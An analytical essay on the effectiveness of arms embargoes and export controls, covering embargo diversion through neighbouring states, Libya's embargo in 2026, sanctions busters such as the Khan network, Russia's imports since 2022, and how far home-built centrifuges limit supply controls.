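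In *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, Klomp (2025) pooled more than 150 estimates from earlier studies. On average, embargoes reduced transfers by a small but statistically significant amount. The effects varied widely, and comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by several parties substantially reduced transfers of major weapons, such as aircraft and armoured vehicles, especially in the first year.

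UN embargoes are mandatory and have the most senders, so Klomp's finding seems to conflict with the weak UN result for small arms. The type of weapon may explain much of the difference. A fighter aircraft is hard to hide and needs years of spare parts and maintenance, whereas a crate of rifles can cross a border in a lorry. Targets may also need time to find other suppliers, which would explain why the effect is stronger in the first year.

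### Do weapons go to the neighbours instead?

If weapons reach an embargoed state through its neighbours, the neighbours' recorded imports should rise. In *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade*, a Predictive Heuristics blog post, Ben Radford estimated that countries bordering an embargoed state import 38 percent more arms than they otherwise would, while the embargoed state imports 63 percent less. A reader, Kerim Can Kavakli, objected that neighbours of any civil war might buy more weapons because they fear the war will spread. Radford replied that his model accounted for conflict, and that civil wars and embargoes coincided less often in his data than one might expect.

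A later comparison by Bove and Böhmelt deals better with this objection, because every country in it borders a state in conflict. Having a neighbour under embargo was associated with a rise of more than 70 percent in a country's imports of major weapons. However, this estimate is fragile because the researchers measured imports on a logarithmic scale, where a year with no imports counts as zero and an average year as about 17. A drop of just three percentage points in the share of years with no imports could produce the whole estimate.

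Bove and Böhmelt report two other results that bear on whether the extra weapons were going to the target. They tracked individual exporters and found that the same country tended to sell less to the embargoed state and more to its neighbours. This fits diversion, but it also fits exporters replacing a lost customer. They also found evidence of a rise in sales to neighbours only where the neighbour and the target were not hostile to each other. A government arming against the target would be expected to buy more when relations were bad, so this result favours diversion over fear, though a friendly neighbour may still fear that the war itself will spread.

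Baronchelli and colleagues found no such rise for small arms. Their estimate was close to zero, and its margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 7 percent for each neighbour under embargo. Under UN embargoes alone, neighbours imported about 10 percent less. That fall came from sporting guns, while imports of military small arms hardly changed.

| | Data | Target's recorded imports | Neighbours' recorded imports |
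|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Heuristics | Legal arms imports by value | Down 63% | Up 38% |
| Bove and Böhmelt | Major weapons, 1960 to 2018 | Down | Up more than 70% |
| Baronchelli and colleagues | Small arms, 1990 to 2017 | Down 33% | No significant change |

The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. Bove and Böhmelt used SIPRI's estimates of the military value of major weapons, which include gifts and military aid. Baronchelli and colleagues used the declared value of small arms passing through customs. But weapon type can't fully explain the conflict, because Bove and Böhmelt also checked the number of small-arms deals and report that their result held.

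Differences in method probably matter too. Bove and Böhmelt measured each neighbour's total imports from all sellers. Baronchelli and colleagues followed each pair of countries separately, and a pair that starts trading only after the embargo has no earlier trade to compare against. Their model may therefore miss the increase if a neighbour finds a new supplier, as one would expect of a country buying for someone else. Short-lived trade is common in the data, where 6,383 of the 9,275 pairs had recorded small-arms trade in ten years or fewer.

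Neighbours of embargoed states probably import more major weapons, but the evidence that those weapons cross the border is circumstantial. Ships and aircraft are unlikely items to smuggle, and the study of the weapons best suited to smuggling found no rise in neighbours' imports. Neither dataset would detect a neighbour that gave its old rifles to the embargoed state and bought new armoured vehicles for itself.

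An embargo's effect on the target's supply depends on how much of the neighbours' extra supply crosses the border. In an invented example, a target's arms imports fall from $60 million to $30 million a year under an embargo. Its three neighbours used to import $40 million each and now import 70 percent more, a combined increase of $84 million. The target's supply has halved if none of the extra weapons cross the border, but it has lost nothing if 36 percent do. Both outcomes would produce the same trade statistics, and Bove and Böhmelt say they do not know the share.

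### Why official figures understate leakage

An embargo changes what sellers report as well as what they sell. Suppose ten countries each sell a government $10 million worth of rifles a year. When the UN imposes an embargo, seven stop, one keeps selling openly and two do so in secret. Customs records will show sales falling by 90 percent, although the true fall is 70 percent.

Baronchelli and colleagues defend customs data by arguing that most large exporters of small arms are democracies that report reliably. That is a good reason to trust the figures for lawful sales, but embargo-breaking sales are more likely to come from governments and traders that do not report them. The researchers filled gaps in the exporters' figures with buyers' reports, which make up 28 percent of the records, but buyers under embargo have an obvious reason not to report their purchases.

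SIPRI's data on major weapons do not depend on customs reports, but they leave out small arms, which Fruchart and colleagues found were the weapons most often moved in breach of embargoes. Neither SIPRI's data nor customs reports cover weapons already in the country, including those that fighters take from peacekeepers, or weapons that the target makes itself, as South Africa did under embargo.

Sellers can also describe weapons as something else. Wassenaar's controls exempt hunting and sporting guns, and several EU countries kept selling such guns to China despite the EU's arms embargo. Baronchelli and colleagues tested whether exporters disguise military weapons as sporting guns and found no rise in sporting-gun exports to embargoed countries. They do not consider this conclusive, because a country's imports of sporting guns rise by about a third when it has a civil war. Trucks, boats and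 drones are harder to classify because the buyer can fit weapons to them after delivery.

Official trade statistics can also make an embargo look more widely violated than it is. If the embargo allows sales to the target country's government, the statistics may list those lawful deliveries as imports by a country under embargo.

### Exemptions for government forces

Such lawful deliveries have become common. Vorrath examined the UN embargoes on Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The Security Council imposed them in very different circumstances, but it later adapted all four to let each country's internationally recognised government receive outside support for its security forces while trying to keep weapons from armed groups. Some deliveries need approval from the Council's sanctions committee for that country.

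There is a sensible argument for exempting a new government from an embargo. Embargoes tend to favour whichever side is already stronger, and a new government may need weapons to take control of its territory. An embargo that covered both sides equally could leave a well-armed militia in charge.

But exemptions create a new source of leakage, because weapons in these countries are at high risk of moving from government stores to the groups the embargo targets. Exemptions also make violations harder to identify. An inspector who finds a militia with new rifles has to work out whether someone smuggled them in or a soldier sold them after they arrived lawfully.

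Vorrath also found that the exemptions were hard to revise when peace efforts stalled. The governments concerned increasingly want the embargoes lifted altogether, and Council members disagree about the timing. Exemptions may also help explain the weak statistical result for UN embargoes, since a country's imports need not fall much if its army can still buy weapons.

### Libya under embargo in 2026

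Libya has been under an arms embargo for 15 years, yet both sides of its conflict have kept arming. The UN Security Council imposed the embargo in 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. The country now has a UN-recognised government in Tripoli, led by Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, and a rival one in the east, backed by the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. In 2021 UN investigators called the embargo "totally ineffective", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*.

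The latest investigation, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report* (2026), covers October 2024 to February 2026 and describes governments openly announcing military cooperation with armed groups across the country. Since 2022, leaders of armed groups in the west and the east have followed a tacit agreement that helps both sides evade the embargo. These groups and their associates control the means of transport, so they are often the intended recipients of the shipments they could stop.

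Smuggled oil gives Libya's armed groups plenty of money. The panel calls oil their most important source of income and reports that more than $3 billion was diverted through one company, Arkenu, in less than two years. The panel also found that Haftar's forces had let others use Libyan territory to send fighters and arms to the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found five states in breach of the arms embargo: Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye (Lester 2026, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*). Italy also helped enforce the embargo in 2024, when it intercepted a shipment from a network of shell companies. Spain stopped another in 2025. The panel counts both among several transfers that the network organised or attempted.

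The European Union's naval mission, Operation IRINI, is the only regional force inspecting ships on the high seas off Libya. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia consider such inspections intrusive. The case of the cargo ship Aya 1 suggests that an inspection does not always stop a delivery.

According to Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI* (2026), a ship left the United Arab Emirates for Benghazi, in eastern Libya, on 1 July 2025. After a tip from American intelligence, a Greek and an Italian frigate stopped it, and on 27 July it went to a Greek port for inspection. Its papers reportedly listed cosmetics, cigarettes and electronics, but it was carrying 240 pickup trucks, 86 of them armoured. Militias often mount machine guns on these models.

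IRINI let the ship continue and asked its crew to sail to Tripoli. The crew went to Misrata instead, unloaded 209 of the vehicles there on 4 August, and delivered the rest to Benghazi three days later. Prime Minister Dbeibah had requested part of the cargo in writing. Twenty-six of the trucks went to an armed group that, according to the panel, has violated human rights at a migrant detention centre.

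A European Union spokesperson told Il Foglio that exemptions to the embargo had allowed the ship to proceed. The panel found that nobody had obtained an exemption before the transfer, and concluded that IRINI had "failed to implement its mandate". Il Foglio itself alleges that Greece wanted to avoid angering Haftar, who could have let more migrants leave for Crete. It also alleges that the trucks were ultimately for the Rapid Support Forces. The ship's owner, the Benghazi businessman Ahmed Alushibe, denies any wrongdoing.

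The Security Council has since renewed the embargo and widened the exemptions. In January 2025 it had already allowed foreign military aircraft and ships to enter Libya temporarily to deliver permitted items, according to Libya Herald's *UN Security Council Resolution 2769 updates Libya sanctions regime* (2025). The Council's April 2026 resolution expressed "grave concern" about continuing violations and noted the panel's finding that the embargo is ineffective where member states control the supply chains to armed groups. It also allowed technical assistance and training to help reunify Libya's security forces, according to UNSMIL, the UN mission there.

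Investigators may also struggle to see what is happening. The panel asked for visas to Libya in April 2025 and received no reply. It asked again in August, obtained them in October and spent 11 days there in November.

Even when the panel identifies a seller, a penalty may not follow. In December 2024 the Singapore shipbuilder Penguin International sold a security vessel and a landing craft to a company in Dubai, and both went to Benghazi. The panel classed the security vessel as a naval-type patrol vessel and the landing craft as dual-use, and considered the transfer a violation.

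Penguin replied that it had built both for commercial use and delivered them unarmed, according to The Straits Times' *UN says Singapore's Penguin International broke Libya arms embargo* (2026). The panel did not recommend sanctions against the company. Penguin learned of the report about six months after it was published. In November 2026 it told investors that UN sanctions were unlikely and that the affair had not materially disrupted its business.

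## Who sells to the target when the main suppliers refuse?

Embargo statistics suggest that some supply usually continues, but they contain little information about who provides it. The sellers' motives affect the price, the volume and how easily others can stop the sales. A great power may lend an ally the money for the purchase, while a trader wants a profit large enough to cover the risk of a fine.

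### The Soviet Union and China after 1950

In December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the United States banned all trade with China. In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, oil and strategic materials, and from 1952 CoCom's members applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union had strategic reasons to fill the gap, since China was its largest ally and was fighting American troops. In agreements of 1950, 1953 and 1954, it undertook to help China build 156 industrial projects, including steelworks, power stations, and factories for lorries, aircraft and machine tools. Soviet institutes designed the plants, and Soviet factories made much of the equipment and trained Chinese engineers to run it. China eventually built about 150 of the projects. It paid for most of this help by exporting food and raw materials and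 by repaying loans, the first of which charged only 1 percent interest.

No network of traders could have supplied China with whole industries, as the Soviet Union did. Soviet supply also made the countries imposing the embargo less willing to maintain it. In 1957 Britain dropped the controls on China that were stricter than those on the Soviet Union, partly because it made little sense to refuse China goods that the Soviet Union could buy and pass on. Most other CoCom members did the same.

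But China now depended on one seller. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had argued in 1953 that pressure on China would strain its alliance with Moscow, because China would ask for more than the Soviet Union could give. In July 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled about 1,400 specialists from China, who took blueprints with them and left many projects unfinished. The two governments had fallen out over ideology, relations with the West and nuclear weapons. These disputes explain the break better than the embargo does, but the break did more damage to China because the embargo had left it with few other sellers of industrial plant.

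### Allies that trade with the target

In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early studied more than 60 years of US economic sanctions and distinguished two kinds of sanctions busters, third states that undercut the restrictions. Some give the target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, but this is rare because it is expensive. More often, a third state trades more with the target because its companies see a profit. Private businesses do most of this trade, though their governments may protect or encourage it.

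The United Arab Emirates is Early's main example of the commercial kind. In the book's introduction, *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, he describes how Dubai grew into the Gulf's leading trade hub partly by supplying Iran, which the United States has sanctioned since 1979. The Emirates' trade with Iran accelerated after they formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. American efforts to tighten the sanctions during the 1990s seem mainly to have raised Emirati profits. When Early visited Dubai in 2005, he saw scores of wooden cargo boats stacked with American products bound for Iran.

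The Emirates fit a wider pattern. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* found that close allies of the state imposing sanctions are more likely than other states to help the target evade them. One likely reason is that an ally can expect a smaller penalty than other states for the same sale, since Washington may hesitate to alienate a government whose bases or votes it needs.

Early considers sanctions busters the primary cause of failed sanctions. By his count, US sanctions failed to achieve their political objective almost 66 percent of the time, and the failed efforts lasted almost nine years on average. Early and Spice (2011), in *Unmasking the Black Knights*, add that the effect of outside help depends on when third states step in, how much they trade and why. Earlier researchers missed this because they recorded only whether a target had such help.

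Like the older sanctions studies, this research measures political concessions, not supply. Causation may also run both ways, because a government that never intends to give in has more reason to look for new trading partners. But research on Russia also points to commercial motives. *Illuminating the role of third-country jurisdictions in sanctions evasion and avoidance (SEA)*, a study of 13 countries, provisionally concludes that economic factors such as dependence on trade with Russia matter at least as much as political ones.

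### Targets that supply each other

A government already under embargo has less to lose from breaking an embargo on another country or group. Fruchart and colleagues found several examples. Yugoslavia supplied Iraq with parts for aircraft and air defences and modernised some Iraqi weapons while both countries were under UN embargo. Libya, also under embargo, helped to arm embargoed groups in West Africa. In 2001 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo and other sanctions on Liberia for supplying embargoed groups in Sierra Leone.

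Trade of this kind can also spread nuclear and missile technology. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how Pakistan bartered uranium enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. Pakistan was short of foreign currency, and North Korea wanted to enrich uranium because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium programme.

According to officials whom Braun and Chyba cite, Pakistan and North Korea had begun planning their missile deal by 1993. Pakistan tested its version of North Korea's Nodong missile in April 1998. That year, the Pakistani laboratory run by A. Q. Khan reportedly began sending North Korea blueprints and parts for centrifuges. Each country got what other suppliers had refused it by trading technology instead of money.

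North Korea still needed materials that Pakistan did not provide. By 2001 it was seeking high-strength aluminium tubing for about 4,000 centrifuges, which could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. Its agents bought British-made tubes from a German company, but authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt. Braun and Chyba count this as a success for export controls, though the North Korean programme had already advanced substantially.

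They warned that such networks would eventually make the controls irrelevant, as members learned to make more of the equipment themselves. That has not happened for most countries, but since 2022 the trade among heavily sanctioned states has gained a much larger customer in Russia, which has bought shells and missiles from North Korea and learned to produce Iran's Shahed attack drones at home. Russia voted for the UN arms embargo on North Korea in 2006, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations.

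### The Khan network

Khan also sold centrifuge technology through a private network. In the early 1970s he worked at a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands, and in 1975 he took design information and a list of component suppliers home to Pakistan, where he used them to build up the country's programme. He and a few senior colleagues later sold the technology abroad, with help from European engineers he knew from the Netherlands, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, and companies in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa.

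The network's services varied with the customer:

- Iran bought two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million. Reportedly, this and other components allowed Iran to assemble 500 working centrifuges by 1995.
- Libya was to receive a complete enrichment plant. Its purchases brought the network an estimated $100 million and included a design for a nuclear weapon.

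A country that buys centrifuge parts from a private seller still needs people who can run the plant. Iran spent less than Libya but built the larger programme. It had its own engineers and workshops, and by 2003 it was building a plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Libya had few people who could put the equipment to work, and it never enriched uranium with what it bought.

In October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto found parts for several thousand centrifuges on a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December, after years of talks about lifting sanctions, and its disclosures exposed the network. But the ship carried more parts, which nobody found until it docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

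"Private" doesn't fully describe the network, because Khan ran a government laboratory and Pakistan denied the trade with North Korea until 2004. Braun and Chyba also ask how European consultants could help Khan for so many years. But unlike Soviet aid to China, the network depended on a few people and on secrecy, and it ended after it was exposed.

### What South Africa paid for oil

Oil traders supplied South Africa when the main exporters refused to. Arab producers stopped selling it oil in November 1973 because of apartheid, but Iran under the shah continued and supplied about 90 percent of its oil imports. Iran stopped too after its 1979 revolution. By then almost every large exporter officially refused to sell to South Africa, although the Security Council never made an oil embargo mandatory.

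Oil continued to reach South Africa, much of it from Gulf states whose governments had banned the trade. The trader Marc Rich, one of the main suppliers, later told his biographer that South Africa had been his most important and profitable business. Buying in secret also exposed South Africa to fraud. One cargo delivered to Durban at the end of 1979 belonged to Shell, and the crew then sank the tanker to hide the theft. South Africa later paid Shell a settlement of about $30 million, on top of what it had paid the swindlers.

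In 1986 President P. W. Botha said that South Africa had spent R22 billion more on oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. That total probably includes stockpiles and the plants that made fuel from coal, because it seems too large to be a price premium alone. South Africa imported roughly 300,000 barrels a day, and most of the extra cost must have come after Iran stopped selling in 1979. Spread over imports from 1979 to 1984, R22 billion is about R33 a barrel, close to the world price of the oil itself. The premiums later revealed in traders' contracts were smaller.

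Even a much lower figure would have been a heavy burden. But oil is a standard product with many sellers, and a government that considers it essential will pay a great deal before it goes without. The embargo made South Africa poorer but did not stop its army or its economy.

### Russia since 2022

Russia's imports since it invaded Ukraine are a much better-documented test. The United States, the European Union, Japan and nine other jurisdictions, including South Korea and Taiwan, restricted sales of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. Their list of 50 high-priority types of goods includes computer chips, radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

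Russia had prepared for export controls by buying early. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records to show that imports of high-priority goods reached $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021, about 50% above the average for the period before the controls.

| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from before the controls |
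|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | Down 46% |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | None |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | Down 10% |

By these figures, Russia needed about five months to find new routes and sellers. Later estimates suggest a larger and longer-lasting fall. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reported that imports of these goods had stayed at less than half their earlier value for an extended period. The July edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that imports had still not recovered.

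Much of the difference comes from the data. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade figures, and the customs records that researchers obtained unofficially have been incomplete since 2023. The 2026 editions therefore rely on what other countries say they sold to Russia. Some have reason to hide these sales, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures at all. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method systematically undercounts evasion. The true fall in 2023 was probably between the two estimates.

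Other studies measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Value of high-priority goods in Russian customs records | Down 10% in 2023 |
| Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions* | Imports of all sanctioned products | Down 27% through 2023 |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions* | Share of high-priority product types that new sales fully replaced | 73% by 2023 |
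| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Value of high-priority goods reported by sellers | Down more than half for an extended period |

Emlinger and Lefebvre's 73 percent counts each product type once, whatever its importance, so Russia could replace most types and still be short of a few that matter greatly. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia's imports of bearings, optical parts and similar components had probably fallen little, because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold it far more of them. Russia had much more trouble getting the most sensitive chips. Hong Kong became its largest source of these, but sold it less than Dutch suppliers alone had before the war.

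### How much of the replacement is Chinese?

China's share of Russia's high-priority imports has risen from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. In the first half of 2025 it sold Russia $1.9 billion of these goods, about 7 percent less than a year earlier, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

Sellers in China often supplied Russia with goods from producers based elsewhere. In the first ten months of 2023, companies in mainland China and Hong Kong made 69 percent of the final sales, but producers headquartered in China accounted for only 41 percent of the goods. Producers from the countries imposing the controls accounted for at least 44 percent, though less than 5 percent of the goods were shipped to Russia from those countries. Some of the goods were made in Asian factories for Western companies.

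The weapons themselves contained even fewer Chinese parts. Of almost 2,800 foreign components that Ukrainian officials catalogued from Russian weapons by early 2024, 95 percent came from producers in the countries imposing controls and 4 percent from Chinese producers. Some of those parts may have been in Russian warehouses before the invasion, but experts who took the weapons apart saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western components with Chinese or Russian ones. The trade has also included AI hardware. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of products made by the American chip company Nvidia since the invasion (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*).

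Russia increased its weapons production despite the controls. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month by the end of 2023.

### What Russia pays

Russia has paid heavily for these goods. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when Russia bought them from countries that had imposed no sanctions. A Bank of Finland study estimated that the prices China charged Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024. Prices of similar goods that China shipped elsewhere rose only 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

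When prices rise, the dollar value of imports can hide a shortage. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports that the value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose by 76 percent between 2021 and 2024, but the quantity fell by 13 percent, so each bearing cost about twice as much. The same problem affects the customs figures for 2023. If prices had risen by 40 percent, for example, a 10 percent fall in value would mean a 36 percent fall in quantity.

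Risinger and Hilgenstock, who give the largest estimate, found that by 2025 Russia was paying about four times as much as China's other customers for high-priority Chinese goods, a premium of about 300 percent. But across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war.

Both can be true. Suppose China normally sells a bearing for $10, while the average world price is $30 because Western makers charge more. If China charges Russia $40, the premium is 300 percent over China's usual price but only 33 percent over the world price. Russia would be paying slightly more for a Chinese bearing than a good Western one costs.

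The target therefore often gets worse goods as well as higher prices. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites Russian survey data in which substitutes, particularly from China, were often of lower quality. Emlinger and Lefebvre also found that Russia's new suppliers had tended to be cheaper before the war, which suggests that their goods were of lower quality. They attribute most of the rise in prices to sellers taking larger profits.

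The size of the premium is uncertain. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they group products and treat extreme prices. They do not claim that the controls caused the whole increase.

### Secondary sanctions

In December 2023 the United States authorised secondary sanctions, penalties on foreigners who deal with a target, against banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's response suggests that such sanctions can work quickly. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million worth of high-priority electronics. A senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024. Monthly sales had reached $137 million by August, then fell to $7 million in September.

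Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the change to the warning, though they think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also contributed. The United States gave Central Asian governments similar warnings, and trade there changed too. Funke and Wende (2025) reach a compatible result in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*. In their three-country trade model, targeted secondary sanctions impede Russia's imports of critical technology.

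The evidence is weaker for China, the most important seller. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Chinese companies charged for risk did not rise immediately after the December 2023 order, as it should have if the order had made them much more nervous. The premium rose later, as Russia became more dependent on China, so bargaining power may explain the increase just as well as fear of penalties does.

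### What slows replacement

The number of capable sellers affects both how much a target can buy and what it pays. Russia could find bearings in several countries, but few countries make the most advanced chips. Machine tools fall in between. Before the war, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools from the countries that now refuse to sell them. China also makes them, and with China supplying them, Russia now imports more than it did before the controls. But Russia has almost no alternative to Chinese machines, and in 2025 it paid a premium of nearly 300 percent for them.

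China is exposed to penalties because it has far more to lose in Europe than in Russia, which takes 3 percent of its goods exports. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) note in *China's Support for Russia* that the European Union bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. They propose offering China better access to European markets in stages if it verifiably ends its military-relevant support for Russia, and imposing penalties if it does not. China could retaliate by withholding minerals and components that Europe needs. Deryugina and Shepotylo consider that risk worth taking and recommend stockpiles and compensation for the member states hit hardest.

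Needing spare parts also makes it slower for a target to replace its suppliers. South Africa could burn oil from any willing trader, but an airline needs parts that fit its aircraft. By early 2024, Russian civil aviation was having trouble getting spare parts, and Bilousova and colleagues expected the air force to face similar problems.

Factories that have built production around a particular foreign input can have the same difficulty. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned produced 14 percent less through 2023, and that neither competitors nor new firms made up the loss. Firms in the military supply chain had similar declines, even though the state was spending heavily on the war.

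## Can the target make what it is denied?

Russian factories lost output after 2022 because they could not quickly replace some of their foreign inputs. With more time, a target may learn to make such goods itself. Sellers can make this harder by withholding tools, materials and know-how, but no agreement among them can rule it out.

Home production limits the damage a restriction can do. In the earlier machine tool example, the best machine was worth $30 million to the target and cost $5 million, so complete denial cost the target $25 million. If the target can build a poorer machine, worth $20 million, for $12 million, it still gains $8 million, and complete denial costs it $17 million. Home production also reduces the bargaining power of a sole willing seller. If that seller offers a machine worth $26 million, it can charge no more than $18 million, because above that price the target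 gains more by building its own.

These figures leave out the years a target may need to learn how. Researchers have studied this most closely for uranium enrichment.

### Kemp's history of the centrifuge

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium in a plant at Oak Ridge that employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, centrifuges could do the same job on a far smaller scale. R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014.

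A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. A longer rotor separates more uranium, but it bends at certain speeds and can break apart. The simplest design, called subcritical, avoids this with a rotor short enough to stay below the first of those speeds. The long rotor of a more powerful supercritical machine, often made of tubes joined by flexible bellows, has to accelerate safely through them.

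A country that can build only basic centrifuges can compensate by building more of them. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. If a basic centrifuge does one unit a year, 5,000 centrifuges will produce that amount annually. With centrifuges five times as productive, the country would need 1,000.

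Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He studied 21 programmes in 20 countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could now muster those resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number of states that built enrichment facilities without outside help at 13 of 20. In both counts, success meant mastering the centrifuge, not making a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges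 independently but never built nuclear weapons.

Kemp concluded that technology was a real barrier at first but faded as one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what a centrifuge needs. "Half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever," he told MIT News in *3 Questions*. He wanted governments to work instead on the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a wish for status. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* makes a related argument about AI, that export controls help only for a limited time as the cost of a capability falls.

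Kemp accepted that controls hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that they force a country to spend time solving problems a supplier could have solved for it. He did not propose scrapping them.

His history is good evidence that a competent state can build a centrifuge by itself. It is weaker evidence that nearly all states can, because the countries he studied had chosen to try. A government with few engineers may never start, so the success rate among countries that tried will overstate the chances of the rest.

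### Why Libya and Iraq failed

Libya and Iraq were among the governments that most wanted nuclear weapons, and both had oil money and foreign help, but neither succeeded. Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions that could not run a research programme. He thinks technology controls made those weaknesses worse. Iraq also ran out of time, because it lost the 1991 Gulf War while its centrifuge work was still at an early stage.

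In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery argues that the centrifuge designs sold by the Khan network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The plans Khan brought from the Netherlands were incomplete and inaccurate, and they were for a supercritical machine that its designers had already abandoned. They also came without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers pick up on the job and cannot fully write down. Khan's team could not ask the designers why they had chosen a particular material or how precisely a part had to fit.

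Pakistan dropped its plan for a simpler subcritical centrifuge in favour of Khan's design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete that design, while countries that developed their own subcritical machines took an average of two.

Khan's customers inherited the same problems. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but according to Montgomery it could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. The common design also helped the programmes' opponents, who learned which parts to look for. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they tracked the centrifuge parts seized in 2003 all the way from the factory. Knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

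Pakistan would not necessarily have finished in two years if Khan had stayed in the Netherlands. The two-year average comes from countries that felt able to manage alone, so some of the four-year difference probably reflects their stronger industries. Montgomery observes that the states that look for help are often the least able to use it. Across a larger set of countries, those that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

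The delays were not permanent either. Iran went on to develop more advanced centrifuges, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces that work and looks for choke points that might still hold it back. North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design than Iran did, and was probably making the parts itself by about 2009. It tested its plutonium bomb in 2006, a year after Montgomery's earlier article, *Ringing in Proliferation*, set out the view that such states were neither as determined nor as advanced as many feared.

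### Delay and giving up

Kemp's evidence concerns whether a state can build a centrifuge if it keeps trying. Many states stop trying, and the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls are part of the reason. Controls that fail to block a programme can still frustrate and delay it, and some governments give up before they succeed. Her book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) treats a weapons programme as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, rather than one continuous effort to get the bomb.

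Delay could matter a lot because a government may drop its programme for a reason unconnected with technology, such as a change of leader or better relations with a rival. If there were a 10 percent chance of this each year, a longer delay would make it more likely that the programme ended before it succeeded.

| Years the programme needs | Chance that it lasts long enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
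| 6 | 53% |
| 15 | 21% |

Romania fits this pattern, since its government fell before its programme had moved beyond laboratory work. But the pattern also limits Koch's argument. If a capable country really can build basic centrifuges in two years, it has little time to change its mind, and controls would have to add several years to make much difference.

Other governments lost interest in nuclear weapons without meeting many setbacks. Montgomery lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among those that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently because they lacked a strong motive. Evidence that a programme was both delayed and abandoned therefore doesn't by itself show that the delay led to the abandonment.

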